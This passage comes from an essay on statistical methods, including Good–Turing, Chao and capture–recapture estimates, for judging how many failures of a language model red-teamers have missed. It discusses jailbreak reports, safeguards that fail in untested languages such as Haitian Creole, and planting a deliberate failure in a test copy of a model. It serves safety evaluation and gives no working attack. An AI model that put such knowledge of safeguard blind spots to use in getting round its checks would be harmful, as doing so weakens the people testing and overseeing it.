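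Chao's formula did less well. After 12 hours it implied a minimum of about 6,370 paths in total. After a week it gave 5,408, of which the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the earlier figure was about 18% too high. One likely reason is that the formula assumes the chance of finding each path stays constant, while this fuzzer concentrates on variations of inputs that have already worked. Red-teamers also learn from their successes, so estimates of what they have missed could be wrong for the same reason.

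A language model may not have a meaningful total number of failures to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, finds no reason to think that the supply of undiscovered software vulnerabilities is limited in practice. A language model accepts an enormous variety of prompts, so its supply of failures could be similarly large. The Good–Turing estimate still makes sense in that case because it gives the chance that the next report is new, without needing a total.

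If $T$ independent reports in a row reveal no new failure, then with 95% confidence the chance that the next one will is at most $1 - 0.05^{1/T}$, or about 5% after 60 reports. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026), which derives this limit for a different kind of discovery, warns that discoveries can also stop because people have become less candid. Red-teamers might similarly stop reporting because they are tired or no longer expect the developer to act.

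### Comparing two teams

Overlap between two separate teams provides another estimate, called capture–recapture. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many marked animals appear in a second catch. Suppose team A finds 30 failures and team B finds 24, with 12 in common. Team B found 12 of A's 30 failures, or 40%. If B was equally good at finding the failures that A missed, its 24 are 40% of the total:

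$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{12} = 60$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers each team found, and $m$ is the number both found. Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12, or 42, which leaves 18 unfound.

According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, engineers have used this method since 1992 on software inspections, in which people read code or documents to find faults. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 48 situations and found that Chapman's small-sample correction was the most suitable of six methods. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives about 59 failures here. The approximate 95% interval runs from 42 to 75, so the two teams may have missed no failures or more than 30.

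*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* was more pessimistic. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger reply that a poor estimate can still lead to the right decision. In their example, inspectors find 20 of 30 faults, and the organization requires them to find at least 57%. An estimate of 24 faults is 20% too low, but the organization correctly accepts the inspection. If the inspectors had found only 15 faults, or 50%, the same estimate would have implied that they had found 63%, and the organization would have wrongly accepted the inspection.

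If the developer fixes team A's failures before team B starts, B can't find them again, so the overlap between the teams can't be used to estimate the total. The developer can instead estimate it from how many fewer failures B finds. In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, Aggarwal and Singh imagine two equal searches that find 80 vulnerabilities and then 60, which implies 80² / (80 − 60), or 320 in all. This method is very sensitive to chance. If the second search had found 70, the estimate would have been 640.

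### Teams that think alike

Capture–recapture gives too low a total when the failures that are easy for one team are also easy for the other. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the two teams' chances of finding a given failure, with averages $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ over all $N$ failures. If the teams work separately, then approximately

$$\frac{\hat{N}}{N} = \frac{\bar p_A\,\bar p_B}{\bar p_A\,\bar p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(p_A, p_B)}$$

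Suppose a model has 100 failures and both teams consist of security researchers. Each team has a 0.6 chance of finding each of the 40 failures that suit their shared training, and a 0.1 chance of finding each of the other 60. On average, each team finds 30 failures, 15 of which the other team also finds, so together they find 45. The estimated total is 30 × 30 / 15, or 60 failures, which would leave 15 to find, but 55 actually remain. This happens even if the teams don't share notes, and sharing would make it worse.

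Teams with opposite strengths have the reverse effect. If team B had a 0.1 chance of finding each of the 40 failures and a 0.6 chance of finding each of the other 60, it would find an average of 40 failures in total, only six of which A had also found. The estimate would be 200. Contrasting teams are better for finding failures, but their small overlap can make the estimate of how many remain too high.

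AI attackers may be especially likely to find and miss the same problems. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four AI models look for numerical loan conditions in company filings. All four missed an estimated one in eight of the filings that contained such a condition. Gun traced all 16 shared misses in a sample to rules that applied to every model, such as which passages it received. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that AI models listed much the same limitations of research papers, while human experts generally listed different ones. A developer that treats four AI attackers as four independent teams will therefore probably underestimate what they have missed.

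### Groups that leave no trace

None of these methods can estimate how many failures exist that nobody on the roster could have found. A failure that appears only in Haitian Creole adds nothing to $f_1$, $f_2$ or the overlap between two English-speaking teams, so the estimates would be the same whether there were no such failures or a hundred.

This is easy to overlook because ecologists and survey researchers use "coverage" differently. Ecologists define sample coverage as the chance that the next observation is of a kind already seen. The 200 reports have an estimated sample coverage of 90%, so another report from the same kinds of testers would have about a 90% chance of describing a known failure. Unlike survey coverage, sample coverage does not depend on who is missing from the sampling frame. A roster of English speakers could therefore reach 99% on a service where half the users write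 in other languages.

Böhme states the same limit for fuzzing. The estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, just as a net can't catch species smaller than its mesh and a light trap may not attract species insensitive to light.

A study of literature searches provides a small real example. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine attempts, some by people and some by AI, to identify studies that belonged in a review. Of 316 eligible studies, seven appeared in the results of only one attempt, in each case an attempt by people. Someone with only the AI results would have had no record of those seven and so could not have counted them even as studies found once. The comparison also can't show how many studies none of the original searches found.

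The Firefox web browser had decades of security review and a mature bug bounty programme. Aggarwal and Singh, who work for the security company HackerOne, report that Claude Opus 4.6 nevertheless filed 112 bug reports on it in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Human testers might have found some of these with more effort, but the result suggests that a new kind of tester can find many flaws in a system that others have searched for years.

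### Adding a small team

A developer can check for a gap by recruiting a few people from an omitted stratum and counting the new failures they find. Suppose the 200 reports came from English and Spanish speakers, and the developer adds ten Haitian Creole speakers, who file 40 reports. Eighteen of these repeat known failures, and the other 22 describe 14 new ones.

If the new testers were just like the original roster, each of their reports would have about a 10% chance of being new, so 40 reports would reveal at most four new failures on average. Even if that chance were 16%, the top of the earlier interval, the probability of finding 14 or more would be below 1%. The original roster was evidently poorly suited to finding some of these failures.

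However, new testers might find new failures in any language just because they bring new ideas. The developer should therefore recruit ten more people from the original frame, with the same pay and instructions, as a comparison team. If this team's 40 reports include five new failures, the omitted stratum has produced nine more. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Since such a gap is suggestive and the cost is low, the developer should then recruit more Haitian Creole speakers.

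The developer can also use the new team's reports to estimate how much work remains in that stratum. If ten of the 14 new failures appear in only one report, the estimated chance that the next Haitian Creole report describes a new failure is 10/40, or 25%. Pooling all 240 reports would hide this. Even if the original 20 single reports still had no match, the combined estimate would be only 30/240, or 12.5%, so the developer should calculate the estimate separately for each stratum.

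If none of the 40 reports revealed a new failure, the upper limit on the chance that another report from that stratum would reveal one would be about 7%. This limit assumes that the reports are independent, which is doubtful when ten people file four each. It also does not apply to speakers of other omitted languages.

Another check is to plant failures in the model. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes software developers adding known flaws to measure how many their testers find. Similarly, an AI developer could train a test copy of its model to give a harmless but recognisable wrong answer to certain questions in Haitian Creole. If the roster never triggered that answer, this would demonstrate a gap in its coverage. Finding planted failures would be weaker evidence of good coverage, because they may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

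### Deciding whether two reports describe the same failure

The estimates depend on how the developer groups reports. In the example with 200 reports, suppose a reviewer decides that four failures reported once are really two failures reported twice. The number reported once falls to 16 and the number reported twice rises to 10, so Chao's minimum falls from 25 to 13. If the reviewer instead splits two of the failures reported twice into four reported once, the minimum rises to 48. The Good–Turing estimate changes much less, from 10% to 8% in the first case and 12% in the second, which is another reason to prefer it.

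Capture–recapture has the same weakness. If reviewers fail to recognise three of the 12 shared failures, the estimated total rises from 60 to 80. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that when ecologists identify animals from genetic samples, laboratory errors create "ghost" individuals that are never caught again, so the population looks too large. False reports also inflate the estimate. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the developer marked 17 of 113 jailbreak reports as not applicable. If one team's list contained the same proportion of invalid findings and none of them matched the other team's, the estimated total would be about 18% too high.

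In security research, the choice of unit can change a count severalfold. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested AI agents on mobile apps and counted 77 test configurations in which an agent triggered a vulnerability, but only 19 distinct vulnerabilities. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) found 2,521 nominally unique groups of attacks on language models in the research literature, which fit into 401 categories.

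In ordinary software, two reports usually describe the same bug if one change to the code fixes both. This test is harder to apply to a language model because retraining can change many replies at once. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* required each category to correspond to a distinct defence. A developer could similarly count two reports as one failure if the same safeguard should have stopped both. The developer should write the rule before testing and have reviewers group the reports without knowing which team filed them. Calculating the estimates with both a broad and a narrow grouping would show how much they depend on the rule.

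When an added team gets dangerous advice from a chatbot in Haitian Creole, reviewers should try the same prompt in English before deciding whether the failure is new. If the chatbot gives the same advice in English, the team has rediscovered a known failure. If it refuses, the failure is new, even if the advice matches an earlier finding. Reviewers who skip this check may classify the failures they are looking for as duplicates.

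The way a developer pays testers can also distort overlap. If the developer rewards only the first person to report a failure, others have little reason to report one they think is already known. Too many failures will then appear only once, and the estimates will be too high. Paying something for duplicates would reduce this problem. Conversely, one person may file many versions of the same trick, which makes a failure look widely known. Counting the testers who found each failure, instead of the reports that describe it, corrects for that.

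### Red teams so far

Published red-team studies seem to use Good–Turing or capture–recapture estimates rarely, if at all, although several now measure variety or progress. *ASPIRE* (2026) calculates how evenly an automated red team's confirmed findings are spread across types of attack and harm. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories its findings reach. Neither measure estimates how many failures remain undiscovered.

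Two other studies come closer to estimating what a roster has missed. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots discovery curves that show the chance of a successful jailbreak after each additional attack strategy, up to a fixed limit. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the share of harmful prompts that the best single version of an attack gets past a model's safeguards with the share that at least one version gets past them. A large gap means the versions succeed on different prompts, so adding another version could be worthwhile. Developers could make the same comparison between testers from different strata.

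*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), which tested AI therapists on simulated patients, comes closest to providing a stopping rule. Its measures reached 95% saturation, the study's threshold for a stable result, after an average of 9.68 patients and a maximum of 23. The study used 30 patients for each therapist, so its averages were probably stable for patients of that kind. But some measures of risk reached saturation after a single patient because the harmful event never occurred. Saturation of this kind provides little evidence that the event is rare, and none about patients unlike the simulated ones.
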